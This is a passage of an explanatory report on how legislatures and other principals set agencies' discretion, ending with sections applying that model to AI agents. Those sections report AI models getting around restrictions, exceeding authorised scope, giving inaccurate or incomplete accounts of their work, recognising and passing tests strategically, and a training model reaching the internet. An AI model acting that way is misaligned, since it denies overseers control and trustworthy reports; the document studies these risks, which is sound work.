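The same data cast doubt on length as a measure of discretion. Longer sections are more likely to delegate, but a formula based on length alone found only 28 percent of the sections that the network identified as delegating. Longer bills delegated in a slightly smaller share of their sections, as users of the length measure would expect, but the relationship was very weak. Bussing and colleagues didn't measure constraints, so the extra words might still be instructions that limit what agencies can do.

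### Appointees choosing among their own staff

Political appointees who run agencies often pass their powers to career civil servants. The supervisor of Alaska's Tongass National Forest, for example, used such a power in 2016 to protect old trees from logging. Congress had given that power to the secretary of agriculture, who passed it to the head of the Forest Service, who passed it to the forest supervisors.

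Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic subdelegation* (2023), collected such transfers from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for 1979 to 2019. They found nearly 1,600 transfers of consequential powers. They used political campaign donations to measure the ideological distance between agency heads and civil servants. Appointees gave away more power when the two groups were closer, as the ally principle predicts.

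This test is closer to the theory than most tests of Congress, because an appointee chooses for herself, whereas a law is a bargain among hundreds of legislators and a president. The delegated power often includes the right to make decisions that are final in practice, and the appointee can't easily fire a civil servant who uses it badly.

Transfers were especially common in the last months before the other party took over. Suppose an appointee is at 0.5, the staff at 0.2, and her likely successor at −0.5. Her quadratic loss is 1 if the successor gets his way and 0.09 if the staff keep the power. Reversing a transfer can be difficult, so even a moderately distant staff may be worth trusting. Feinstein and Nou argue that appointees transfer power to civil servants to protect their policies from the next administration. This would also explain why the first Trump administration, though hostile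 to the civil service, transferred more powers in each of its first two years than the Obama administration had in any year.

The records are incomplete, however. The Environmental Protection Agency lists its transfers in manuals on an internal server, and some appointees may informally tell a subordinate to decide. If appointees were more likely to publish transfers to people they trusted, perhaps to make those transfers harder to undo, the data would exaggerate the role of agreement. Donations are also a doubtful guide to the views of civil servants who don't donate.

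### Evidence about uncertainty

Lowande and Shipan (2021), in *Where Is Presidential Power?*, asked scholars to judge how much discretion presidents have in 54 policy areas. Each scholar saw 20 random pairs of areas and chose the area in each pair where the president had more discretion. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale. In a common model of this type, if scholars choose trade over education 73 percent of the time, the two areas are one unit apart.

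The experts rated presidents as having more discretion in foreign policy than in domestic policy. This fits the uncertainty principle, because presidents usually know much more than Congress about events abroad. But the difference could also arise because presidents can act faster and the Constitution gives them some powers directly. The experts may also have been repeating a familiar theory, because political scientists have argued since the 1960s that presidents are stronger in foreign affairs. The ratings don't follow changes in party control, so they can't test the ally principle.

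Presidents may not pass their discretion on to agencies. In *Unilateral Action Reconsidered*, Benn (2024) scored 1,641 presidential directives by how much authority they gave agencies and how much flexibility in using it. Executive orders on foreign policy gave less of both than domestic ones. Bolton and Thrower found no clear difference in discretion between foreign and domestic agencies, although partisan disagreement reduced discretion only for domestic agencies.

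Benn also compared executive orders that agencies had drafted with those from the White House. Agency-drafted orders allowed less discretion, possibly because an agency that helps to write an order has already put its knowledge into the text. That would leave less uncertainty for later, much as an honest committee report does in Epstein and O'Halloran's model. An agency might also ask for a precise order to protect itself from later pressure.

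Clinton and colleagues tested the uncertainty principle by looking at how many of an agency's programmes had valid performance measures. Laws tended to be longer where results were easier to measure, as the principle predicts, but the estimates were imprecise. Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, examined the laws behind major regulations from two separate years. The group argues that Congress can write detailed instructions and often has, but accepts that Congress rarely sets standards that require technical fact-finding, such as the limit on lead in drinking water. That pattern is consistent with the uncertainty principle, although the group aimed to show that broad delegation isn't inevitable.

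### Party control compared with measured distance

The results for disagreement vary with how researchers measure both disagreement and discretion.

| Study | Measure of discretion | Measure of disagreement | Effect of more disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and O'Halloran | Delegating provisions, reduced for constraints | Party control | Less discretion |
| Bolton and Thrower | Budget per page of instructions | Party control | Less discretion |
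| Bussing and colleagues | Share of sections that delegate | Party control | No clear effect |
| Bussing and colleagues | Share of sections that delegate | Distance from agencies | Less delegation |
| Clinton and colleagues | Shortness of the law | Distance from the agency | More discretion, then less |
| Feinstein and Nou | Powers passed to civil servants | Distance between appointees and staff | Fewer transfers |

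Both studies that find an effect of party control include constraints in their measure of discretion, whereas Bussing and colleagues count only grants of authority. The long decline in discretion that Epstein and O'Halloran found also came from added constraints. Congress may respond to an opposing president mainly by attaching more constraints to authority it would have granted anyway. In the model, this response is a smaller d, which a count of delegating sections wouldn't detect. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differ in period and method.

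Two of the three studies that use measured distance support the ally principle. But Bussing and colleagues rely on the same survey estimates as Clinton and colleagues, so the two studies' results aren't fully independent. Feinstein and Nou's evidence is more independent, but it concerns appointees, who may not want the same things as Congress.

Bolton and Thrower do the most to separate disagreement from complexity, because they follow the same agencies over time. They also largely avoid the problem of laws that never passed, since committees write appropriations reports every year. Bussing and colleagues reduce that problem by including bills that passed only one chamber. Differences in capacity are harder to rule out. Clinton and colleagues adjust for the share of technical and professional employees in each agency and find no clear effect, but this measure reveals little about whether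 Congress had enough staff to write detailed laws. Bolton and Thrower suggest that Congress may be unable to instruct the largest departments closely, which could explain why those departments get more money per page than independent agencies do.

A stronger test would follow the same agencies through changes in control of Congress. It would use a separate estimate of each agency's position and count grants apart from constraints. When the House passes from Democrats to Republicans, a liberal agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency should lose discretion and a conservative one such as the Department of Homeland Security should gain it. Changes in the number of congressional staff or in the general style of legislation would be much less likely to move the two agencies' discretion in opposite directions.

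## Evidence from American states, parliaments and the European Union

Congress is a full-time, well-staffed legislature, so studies of it can't show whether a part-time one would respond to disagreement in the same way. American states, foreign parliaments and the European Union vary much more. The ally principle holds fairly well there, but only under certain conditions. In the states, for example, disagreement between the branches seems to produce more detailed laws only where legislators earn enough to make the job worth their time. Studies that compare legislatures test the uncertainty principle less well, because they usually cover laws on a single subject to keep the comparison fair.

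### Medicaid laws in 48 states

In *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) compared state laws on Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme that pays for medical care for people on low incomes. Every state had reason to act on Medicaid at about the same time, because programme payments rose from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996, and supporters of national health reform turned to the states after it failed. Democrats typically cared more about patients' access to care and Republicans more about costs and providers, so a governor and a legislature from different parties had reason to disagree.

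Huber and his co-authors counted the new words that legislatures in 48 states added to Medicaid law in 1995 and 1996, excluding appropriations bills. They took more words to mean less discretion for agencies. For example, Alaska's law on managed care, at just over 600 words, told the health department to set up at least two pilot projects and let it decide which patients had to take part. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words for similar projects, and specified who should enrol, how to notify them and when to turn them away. State totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California, with an average of 24,681.

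In some states with divided government, the other party held both chambers, and the legislature could oppose the governor as a bloc. In others, the governor's party held one chamber, which had little reason to restrict the governor's agencies. Huber and colleagues measured legislatures' capacity by members' pay, since better-paid members stay longer and don't need a second job. They also noted which legislatures could veto an agency's rules.

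The table is based on their main estimates, which cover 38 states outside the South. Each figure is the difference in the number of new words compared with a state where the governor's party controls both chambers.

| Legislators' annual pay | Both chambers opposed | Both opposed, with a veto over rules | One chamber opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $20,000 | 20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
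| $30,000 | 42,600 | 17,100 | −4,700 |
| $40,000 | 65,100 | 39,600 | 400 |

When both chambers oppose the governor, disagreement makes statutes longer if legislators are paid more than about $11,000, as they were in 29 of the 48 states. When only one chamber opposes the governor, the threshold is about $39,000, which legislators' pay reached in only six states. A legislative veto over agency rules shortens statutes by about 25,500 words, presumably because a legislature that can reject bad rules later has less need to prevent them through detailed statutes.

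This fits the earlier example in which a legislature that found limits hard to write ignored moderate disagreement. The negative estimates fit less well, because they imply that a legislature too weak to write detailed laws writes much less under a hostile governor than under a friendly one, when it should write about the same amount. Gridlock may be the reason. The count covers all the Medicaid laws a state passed, so it falls when bills fail as well as when laws are vague. Huber and colleagues adjust for each state's Medicaid spending, which should capture some of the demand for new laws, but not for the number of bills a divided government passed.

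The estimates also come from few states, and the one for pay in split legislatures is especially imprecise, so the $39,000 threshold is very rough.

Huber and colleagues excluded the southern states because southern Democrats were more conservative than Democrats elsewhere, so party labels were a poor guide to disagreement. When they added the ten southern states and estimated effects for them separately, divided government made no clear difference there. The ally principle predicts this if the southern parties were close on Medicaid. But with only ten states, an effect could easily go undetected.

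The evidence did not support several rival explanations. States with closer elections did not write longer laws, which counts against the idea that politicians add detail when they expect to lose power. Recent changes in party control did not matter either. The salary of the state's top health official, a proxy for the agency's competence, had no clear effect, but a salary $20,000 higher could plausibly go with anything from 14,000 fewer words to 18,000 more. That estimate is too imprecise to settle whether legislatures give competent agencies tighter instructions, as Huber and McCarty predict.

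*The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* (Huber and Shipan 2002) reports that a case study of Michigan also confirmed the importance of divided government. None of this evidence tests the uncertainty principle, because all the laws are about Medicaid.

### What length and grammar can show

A law with the wording "the department may charge any fee it considers reasonable" gives the department far more discretion than one with the wording "the department may charge a fee of $5", although the two are almost the same length and have nearly the same grammar. Counting words therefore measures discretion only if, on average, legislatures use extra words to give instructions. That is plausible for two laws that set up the same kind of programme, but less so for a state's total legislative output, which also grows when the legislature creates new programmes and gives agencies new powers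 to run them.

A count of the word "may" treats "the department may inspect a clinic" and "a patient may appeal" alike, although only the first gives an agency a choice. A sentence's grammar at least shows who receives the power. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, by Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, describes software that parses each sentence to find the legal provision, the agent and the action delegated to it. The software matched human coders better than counting verbs such as "may" did, though it still made a fair number of mistakes.

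Vannoni and his co-authors found that state legislatures wrote more detailed laws after reforms that made agencies more independent, and that they delegated more to governors of their own party. The ally principle predicts both results, the first because an independent agency is freer to pursue its own goals. But if the reforms also made officials more competent, Huber and McCarty's model predicts the same increase in detail even if legislatures and agencies disagreed no more than before.

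### When state courts strike down delegation

Supporters of a stronger nondelegation doctrine expect legislatures to write the details of laws themselves once courts stop letting them delegate that work to agencies. Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, call this the "Field of Dreams Theory", after the film. Because state courts routinely enforce the doctrine and federal courts almost never have, they matched state supreme courts' nondelegation decisions to the text of state statutes, using software to find language that delegates or leaves things unspecified.

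Legislatures delegated somewhat less after courts enforced the doctrine, at least by some measures, though an earlier study by Edward Stiglitz had found no measurable effect. Walters and Ash estimate that the rulings explain only about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation, which they consider small and similar to the influence of several other factors.

The share of variation that the rulings explain depends on both how common they are and how much each one matters. If half of all observations came after such a ruling, 1.5 percent would mean a difference in delegation of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and if only one in twenty did, it would mean more than half a standard deviation. So a single ruling could affect delegation a good deal in its state, even if such rulings explain little about why states differ.

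Walters and Ash also found some evidence that enforcement led to vaguer laws, with more language that expresses a hope instead of giving an order. A legislature that can't openly delegate to an agency may get a similar result by writing vaguely. If so, a researcher who counted only explicit grants of power would overstate how much work the legislature had taken back.

Congress might not respond to pressure from judges at all. Walters and Ash recount how, in June 2021, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that only new legislation could extend a federal ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congressional leaders tried to pass a bill but couldn't get a majority, then urged the White House to extend the ban under existing law. It did, and the Supreme Court struck the extension down.

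### Coalitions and minority governments

In a parliamentary system, the executive normally needs the legislature's support to stay in office, so party control of separate branches is a poor measure of disagreement. The conflict is often within the government. Suppose a party at 0 governs with a partner at 0.5, and the partner runs the labour ministry. With a shock between −1 and 1, the first party would want to hold the minister to a limit of R − a = 0.5. If it governed alone, it would not need to limit its own minister.

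The partner has to agree to that limit, and might do so in return for limits on the ministries it doesn't run. This differs from a state where the governor's party holds one chamber, because only the governor's party has an executive to protect. Coalition politics can therefore produce detailed laws where American divided government often produces stalemate.

Huber and his co-authors expected minority governments, which need votes from parties outside the cabinet, to face more conflict than single-party majorities, and unstable cabinets to have less capacity to write detailed laws. *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems* (Huber and Shipan 2002) applied the theory to labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. These countries had not all been forced to legislate on one subject at the same time, as the American states had with Medicaid, so Huber and Shipan needed another way to compare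 laws on similar issues.

Statute length is a riskier measure for comparing parliamentary countries than American states, because languages and drafting habits differ. A single German compound can take three words in English. A drafter who expects judges to read a statute narrowly may list every case, while one elsewhere states a general rule, regardless of how much either parliament trusts its ministers. Comparing statutes from the same country under different governments would avoid much of this problem.

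Coalition partners can also control each other's ministers without writing longer laws. *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review* examines more than 300 government bills from two parliamentary democracies. It argues that delegating to ministers causes more problems on issues that divide the coalition, and that partners can use parliament's review of bills to deal with them. A test of the ally principle therefore needs to measure disagreement issue by issue. Two parties may agree on labour law and be far apart on immigration, so recording only that a country has a coalition government would miss most of the variation.

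### Two kinds of agent in the European Union

National governments vote on European laws in the Council of Ministers, which can leave the details to the European Commission, the Union's executive, or to the member states' administrations. In *Delegating Powers in the European Community*, Franchino (2004) adapted Epstein and O'Halloran's theory to this choice and tested it on 158 major acts.

Franchino found that the Council gives the Commission more authority when the Council acts by qualified majority, a rule under which most governments must agree but no single one can block a law. A simple example, not his own model, shows how the voting rule could matter. Suppose three governments are at −0.6, 0 and 0.6, the Commission is at 0.5, and σ² is 1/3. If the governments do not delegate, policy is fixed at 0.

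| Government | Loss under the fixed policy | Loss if the Commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Two of the three governments gain from delegating. They can do so under majority voting, but the first government blocks them under unanimity, even though all three have the same preferences as before. Each government follows the ally principle, but the voting rule determines whose distance from the Commission affects the outcome.

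The Commission also gets more authority when a law requires general managerial skills at the European level. When a law requires knowledge of the policy itself, Franchino found that the Council relies mainly on national administrations and secondarily on the Commission. This complicates the uncertainty principle, because a harder problem may increase one agent's authority while reducing the other's.

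For instance, suppose national officials always know the shock but have a bias of 0.5, while the Commission has a bias of 0.2 but learns the shock a quarter of the time. The Council loses 0.25 by relying on national officials and 0.04 + 0.75σ² by relying on the Commission. When σ² is 0.2, the Council loses 0.19 with the Commission, which is the better choice. When σ² rises to 1/3, it loses 0.29 with the Commission, so national officials are better. The Council still delegates, but greater uncertainty has shifted discretion from the Commission to national officials. A researcher who looked only at the Commission would wrongly count this as evidence against the uncertainty principle.

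In his 2007 book, Franchino argues that the European Commission's limited expertise and biased views reduce delegation to it. According to the book, the European Parliament systematically tries to limit national administrations' discretion and give the Commission more. Parliament tries hardest to restrict national officials when it disagrees with the ministers, as the ally principle predicts for a legislature that expects those officials to follow their ministers' wishes.

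The effect of conflict among the ministers themselves is less predictable. Franchino (2005), in *A Formal Model of Delegation in the European Union*, shows that more conflict does not necessarily reduce discretion when there are many administrators and a law needs broad agreement. One possible reason is that each government wants tight limits on other countries' officials and loose ones on its own, and a high voting threshold lets it block any law that restrains its own.

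These tests depend on people reading laws and coding each provision. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2020) trained software on a tenth of the provisions Franchino had coded by hand and reproduced one of his main findings. Their method makes it practical to measure delegation in decades of European law, but the software repeats any mistakes in how the original coding defines discretion.

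Governments may also delegate to make a promise believable, as some do with central banks. Giandomenico Majone argued that governments delegate to the Commission sometimes for this reason and sometimes for efficiency. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions and found that governments generally attached more constraints to powers delegated for credibility than to those delegated for efficiency. One would expect the opposite, since any control governments keep lets them go back on the promise. They may have expected an agent chosen for its independence to disagree with them, which would give them a reason to constrain it even if that made their promise less believable.

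## Setting the discretion of AI systems

A company that lets an AI agent work on its software faces much the same choice as Congress does with an expert agency. The agent may be able to fix a fault that the staff don't understand, but it may also do things the company never wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent needs freedom to use its greater abilities, but that this freedom causes problems when its goals differ from the principal's.

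### From agencies to AI systems

Each part of the basic model has a rough counterpart.

| In the model | For a legislature | For the user of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias a | Distance from the agency's ideal point | Measured misalignment |
| Shock ω | What the legislature doesn't know about a policy's effects | What the user doesn't know about the task |
| Limit on policy | What the law permits | What the AI may do without approval |

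Suppose a user asks an AI agent to speed up a slow database. The policy p is how much the agent changes, and the shock depends on what is wrong with the database. An agent with a positive bias changes more than the user wants, perhaps by rewriting code that needed only a small repair. The cap is the largest change it may make without asking.

A user who doesn't know the AI's exact bias can use the formula for an agency with an unknown bias, c = R − √E[a²], where √E[a²] is the *root-mean-square bias*, the square root of the average squared bias. If it is 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 on an unfamiliar task with R = 1 and 0.2 on a more familiar one with R = 0.5. The same AI should therefore get more than three times as much discretion on the unfamiliar task, consistent with the uncertainty principle. With a known bias of 0.3, delegating reduces the user's expected loss from 0.333 to 0.072 on the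 unfamiliar task, but only from 0.083 to 0.054 on the familiar one. If R is 0.3 or less, the user should do the task herself.

Congress has to accept an agency's goals largely as they are, whereas a developer can retrain an AI system. Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three steps, in which the principal works out what she wants, conveys it to the system, and gets the system to turn it into the right actions. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from poor instructions and shrink when the user writes better ones.

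*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, lists features of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including uncertainty, how serious a failure would be, whether it can be undone, and how easily the user can verify the result. Of these, the cap formula covers only uncertainty. Multiplying every loss by ten, for example, does not change the best cap. Verification matters as oversight did for agencies, because a user who can check the work can delegate to a more misaligned system.

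### When unfamiliar tasks call for less discretion

The formula gives more discretion on unfamiliar tasks because it holds the bias constant while R rises. That assumption is doubtful for a trained system, which may behave well on tasks like those in its training and worse on others. If the root-mean-square bias rises by more than R does, the best cap falls.

The table compares an AI whose bias is always 0.2 with one whose bias is 0.8R².

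| R | Cap with a bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.8R² | Cap with that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The second AI should get the most discretion on moderately unfamiliar tasks. This pattern requires more than a bias that grows with R. If the bias were always half of R, for example, the best cap would also be half of R and would keep rising as R grew.

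A user who measures an AI's alignment on one kind of task and applies the result to another can lose more than if she had done the task herself. Suppose she tests the second AI at R = 0.5, finds a bias of 0.2, and assumes that the bias is the same at R = 1. She then sets a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and her expected loss is 0.41, compared with 0.33 if she had done the task herself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence for this pattern. It describes a new model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that the new model failed in ways that tests designed for shorter work had missed. A user usually knows less about the right way to do a week's open-ended research than about a ten-minute repair, though long tasks aren't always uncertain ones. OpenAI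 gives no figures for how quickly the problem grew, so its account can't show that bias rose faster than uncertainty.

### When the AI may be an enemy

A single bias may be the wrong way to describe an AI system that is probably aligned with its user but might be working against them. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who can't tell whether her AI is aligned and tries to maximise her payoff, or misaligned and tries to minimise it.

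In their main example, the AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows the success rate in each age group but not how other information about patients, such as a scan, relates to success. She can limit the AI in two ways:

- She can fix the share of each group that receives treatment, so that the AI chooses only who fills the quota.
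- She can restrict the information it gets, so that nothing it sees could put a patient's chance of success outside a range she has chosen.

She judges each design by its best and worst cases. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the information is as useful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the information helps it do harm. Her score is η times the worst-case payoff plus (1 − η) times the best-case payoff, so a higher η means more caution.

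Suppose 4/9 of young patients would benefit from treatment, and η is 5/8. If the designer gives the AI unrestricted information and has it treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI treats exactly those who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI treats only patients who wouldn't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. The designer's score is therefore −1/9, so she would do better to treat nobody.

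Changing the quota doesn't help. Fudenberg and Liang show that when information is unrestricted, each unit of best-case gain exposes the designer to a unit of worst-case loss. The *frontier*, the set of best- and worst-case combinations she can't improve on, is then a straight line with a slope of −1. She ignores the AI at one end and relies on it fully at the other.

Restricting the AI's information improves the trade-off. Suppose the restriction ensures that no patient's chance of success, given what the AI sees, is below 1/3, and the designer lowers the quota to 1/6. An aligned AI still finds patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI at worst chooses patients with a 1/3 chance of success, for a payoff of −1/18. The designer's score is now 1/36, the highest she can get.

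In a group where treatment usually fails, the best restriction lets the AI see information that clearly identifies patients who would benefit, but not information that clearly identifies those who would not. In a group where treatment usually works, the best restriction is the reverse, because the AI is useful there for finding the exceptions who should go untreated.

As the designer becomes less cautious, she delegates to the AI for one group after another, starting with the group whose success rate is closest to one-half. The last column, calculated from their model, gives the η at which she stops relying on the AI for each of the three groups in their example.

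| Age group | Success rate | Distance from 1/2 | Cut-off for η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The designer should start where the decision is closest, which isn't always where she is most uncertain. The two coincide, as the uncertainty principle would suggest, when a wrong treatment does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. The decision is then closest at a success rate of one-half, where the outcome is also hardest to predict. If the harm is four times as large, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 0.8. A group with a success rate of 0.9 then comes before the young patients, although its outcomes are more certain.

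As with agencies, withholding information works here because a less informed agent is sometimes easier to control than an expert. But the designer must know how much the AI could learn from what she gives it. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who removes race from a hiring system's data, but the system then infers it from names, addresses and schools. A more capable system can presumably draw more such inferences, so the designer's limits may be looser than she thinks.

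Fudenberg and Liang also consider only perfect alignment and perfect opposition, and leave partial alignment for later work. A system that does somewhat too much would rarely choose the worst possible patients, so their results are probably too cautious for such a system.

### Trusting an AI with one task or with every task

A user might reasonably let an AI agent repair her database but not manage her staff. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* why trusting an AI with every decision requires much more than trusting it with one kind of decision. They judge an agent by its alignment, its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it).

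Even a small bias in an AI rules out delegating every possible decision to it. Suppose the user's ideal point is 0 and the AI's is 0.3. If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 0.4, the AI picks 0.4, because it is closer to 0.3. An AI with a bias of only 0.01 makes the same kind of mistake when the choice is between 0 and 0.015. A user who delegated every decision would have to delegate these too. To delegate one kind of task, the user only needs the AI to do better on average than she would, so she can tolerate a few bad choices.

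An AI with the user's exact goals can also fail the test. If it is right only 70 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident, it will accept bets that need an 80 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, and the user would do better to refuse them. Delegating everything to an aligned AI requires what Herrmann and colleagues call *total trust*. Whenever the user learns that the AI expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount herself. If the AI's goals may also differ from hers, learning its beliefs and goals must lead her to agree with its preference between any two actions.

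Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, an AI puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. It always rains after a forecast of 60 percent and never after a forecast of 40 percent, so the AI is badly underconfident. A user who would otherwise put the chance at 50 percent can still let the AI decide whether to accept any simple bet on rain. The AI will turn down some good bets, but she would have turned those down too.

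In another example, Bob's goals differ from Alice's. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. She would lose $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the box before deciding, but he weighs each gain or loss by its square root. A loss of $400 therefore matters to him only four times as much as a gain of $25, instead of sixteen times, and he opens the box too readily. Alice still earns about $23 on average from his choices. An equally informed agent who shared her goals would earn her $29.

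Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50. That doesn't follow from their set-up, because any fee above $23 would leave her worse off than keeping the box shut. But the general point holds for lower fees.

An agent's reach, meaning the set of problems it can face, can matter more than its alignment or accuracy. In the paper's example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones, and each faces one of their boxes at random. They have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice's expected payoff is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, so she would gain by using Bob even if he kept 1 for himself. Reach can also do harm, since an agent with internet access can cause damage that would be impossible offline. A user can therefore limit an AI by restricting which problems it faces, as well as by capping what it does about them.

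### Alignment tests as evidence

All these calculations require an estimate of misalignment, which usually comes from tests. Suppose an AI has the same odds as the mixed agency discussed earlier, a 90 percent chance of a bias of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of a bias of 0.9. With R = 1, the best cap before any test is 0.70. An AI with the smaller bias always passes the test. The table shows how the best cap after a pass depends on how often an AI with the larger bias also passes.

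| Chance that the more biased AI passes | Chance that an AI that passed is the more biased one | Best cap after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.70 |

In the last row, the test is useless. This could happen if a misaligned AI recognised every test and behaved well until the test was over.

Sampling error also limits what tests can show, even if the AI never recognises that it is being tested. After 1,000 tests without a serious failure, a true failure rate of 0.3 percent is still consistent with the results at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An AI with that rate would have about 3,000 serious failures in a million tasks.

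In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose a way to test an AI that might behave strategically. The principal makes tests look exactly like real tasks and runs fresh copies of the AI so that none can remember earlier tests. A misaligned AI that behaves well may then waste a real opportunity to pursue its own goal, but one that behaves badly may fail a test and never get that opportunity.

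Suppose a misaligned AI gets 1 if it does what it prefers in the real task, −1 if it does what the principal prefers, and 0 if she never deploys it. It can't tell tests from the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability in both. If the principal requires it to pass one test, it does best by behaving well with probability one-quarter, so it passes a quarter of the time. If she requires four passes, the best probability rises to 0.4, but the AI passes all four tests only 2.6 percent of the time. More tests therefore catch more misaligned systems, and any that still pass behave somewhat better in the real task.

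Chen and colleagues show that a principal who commits to her testing policy and runs enough tests can screen out almost every misaligned AI, even when the AI gets noisy clues about whether a task is real. But those clues may be getting better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, and thezvi argues that, given this difference, the similar scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

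That may be too strong, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But if recognition raised a misaligned model's chance of passing from 20 to 50 percent in the table, the same pass would justify a cap of 0.77 instead of 0.83. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated internal use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Tests that closely resemble real work should be harder to recognise.

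### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's long-horizon model had already disproved a mathematical conjecture when the company let some staff use it under monitoring. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model got around the restrictions meant to stop it and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. The persistence that made the new model useful on hard problems also made it more likely to exceed its authority.

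OpenAI paused access. According to its July account, it then built new tests from the failures and trained the model to keep track of instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole session rather than each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

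OpenAI's decisions fit the theory well. It reduced the model's discretion when it found more misalignment than it had expected, and restored some after training had lowered the bias and monitoring had improved. But because OpenAI changed the model and the monitoring together, we can't tell from this case how much discretion it would have restored if only alignment had improved. OpenAI was also judging its own safeguards.

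In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to abandon a task unfinished.

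Under the cap formula, such a model would normally get a tighter limit, and none of the reported failures shows that its bias was large enough to justify no discretion at all. But these were failures to respect limits, so a tighter limit written into the instructions might not have helped. Inaccurate reports also weaken review after the fact, because a user can't easily correct an action that the model hasn't disclosed.

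A separate incident shows that detecting a problem does not immediately stop it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, in training and supposedly offline, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

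OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI had evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and set up Control Room before letting staff use the model more widely in Codex.

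OpenAI held back a model that tested worse than its predecessor and released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, that tested about the same, as the ally principle would suggest. The fit isn't perfect, because GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and OpenAI released it while still investigating why.

### Limits that an AI can ignore

The cap formula assumes that the agent can't exceed the cap. For an AI system, whether this assumption holds matters more than measuring the bias precisely. Suppose R = 1 and an AI has a bias of 0.1, except for a 1 percent chance that something has gone wrong and its bias is 5. If the cap always holds, the best cap is about 0.79 and the user's expected loss is only 0.02. The badly misaligned version would always choose the cap, but it couldn't go beyond it.

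If that version can ignore the cap, it produces an outcome of 5 and a loss of 25. The user's expected loss rises to 0.26, not much below the 0.33 she would lose by doing the task herself. If the chance of such a failure is 2 percent instead of 1, her expected loss is 0.51, and she shouldn't delegate, whatever cap she sets.

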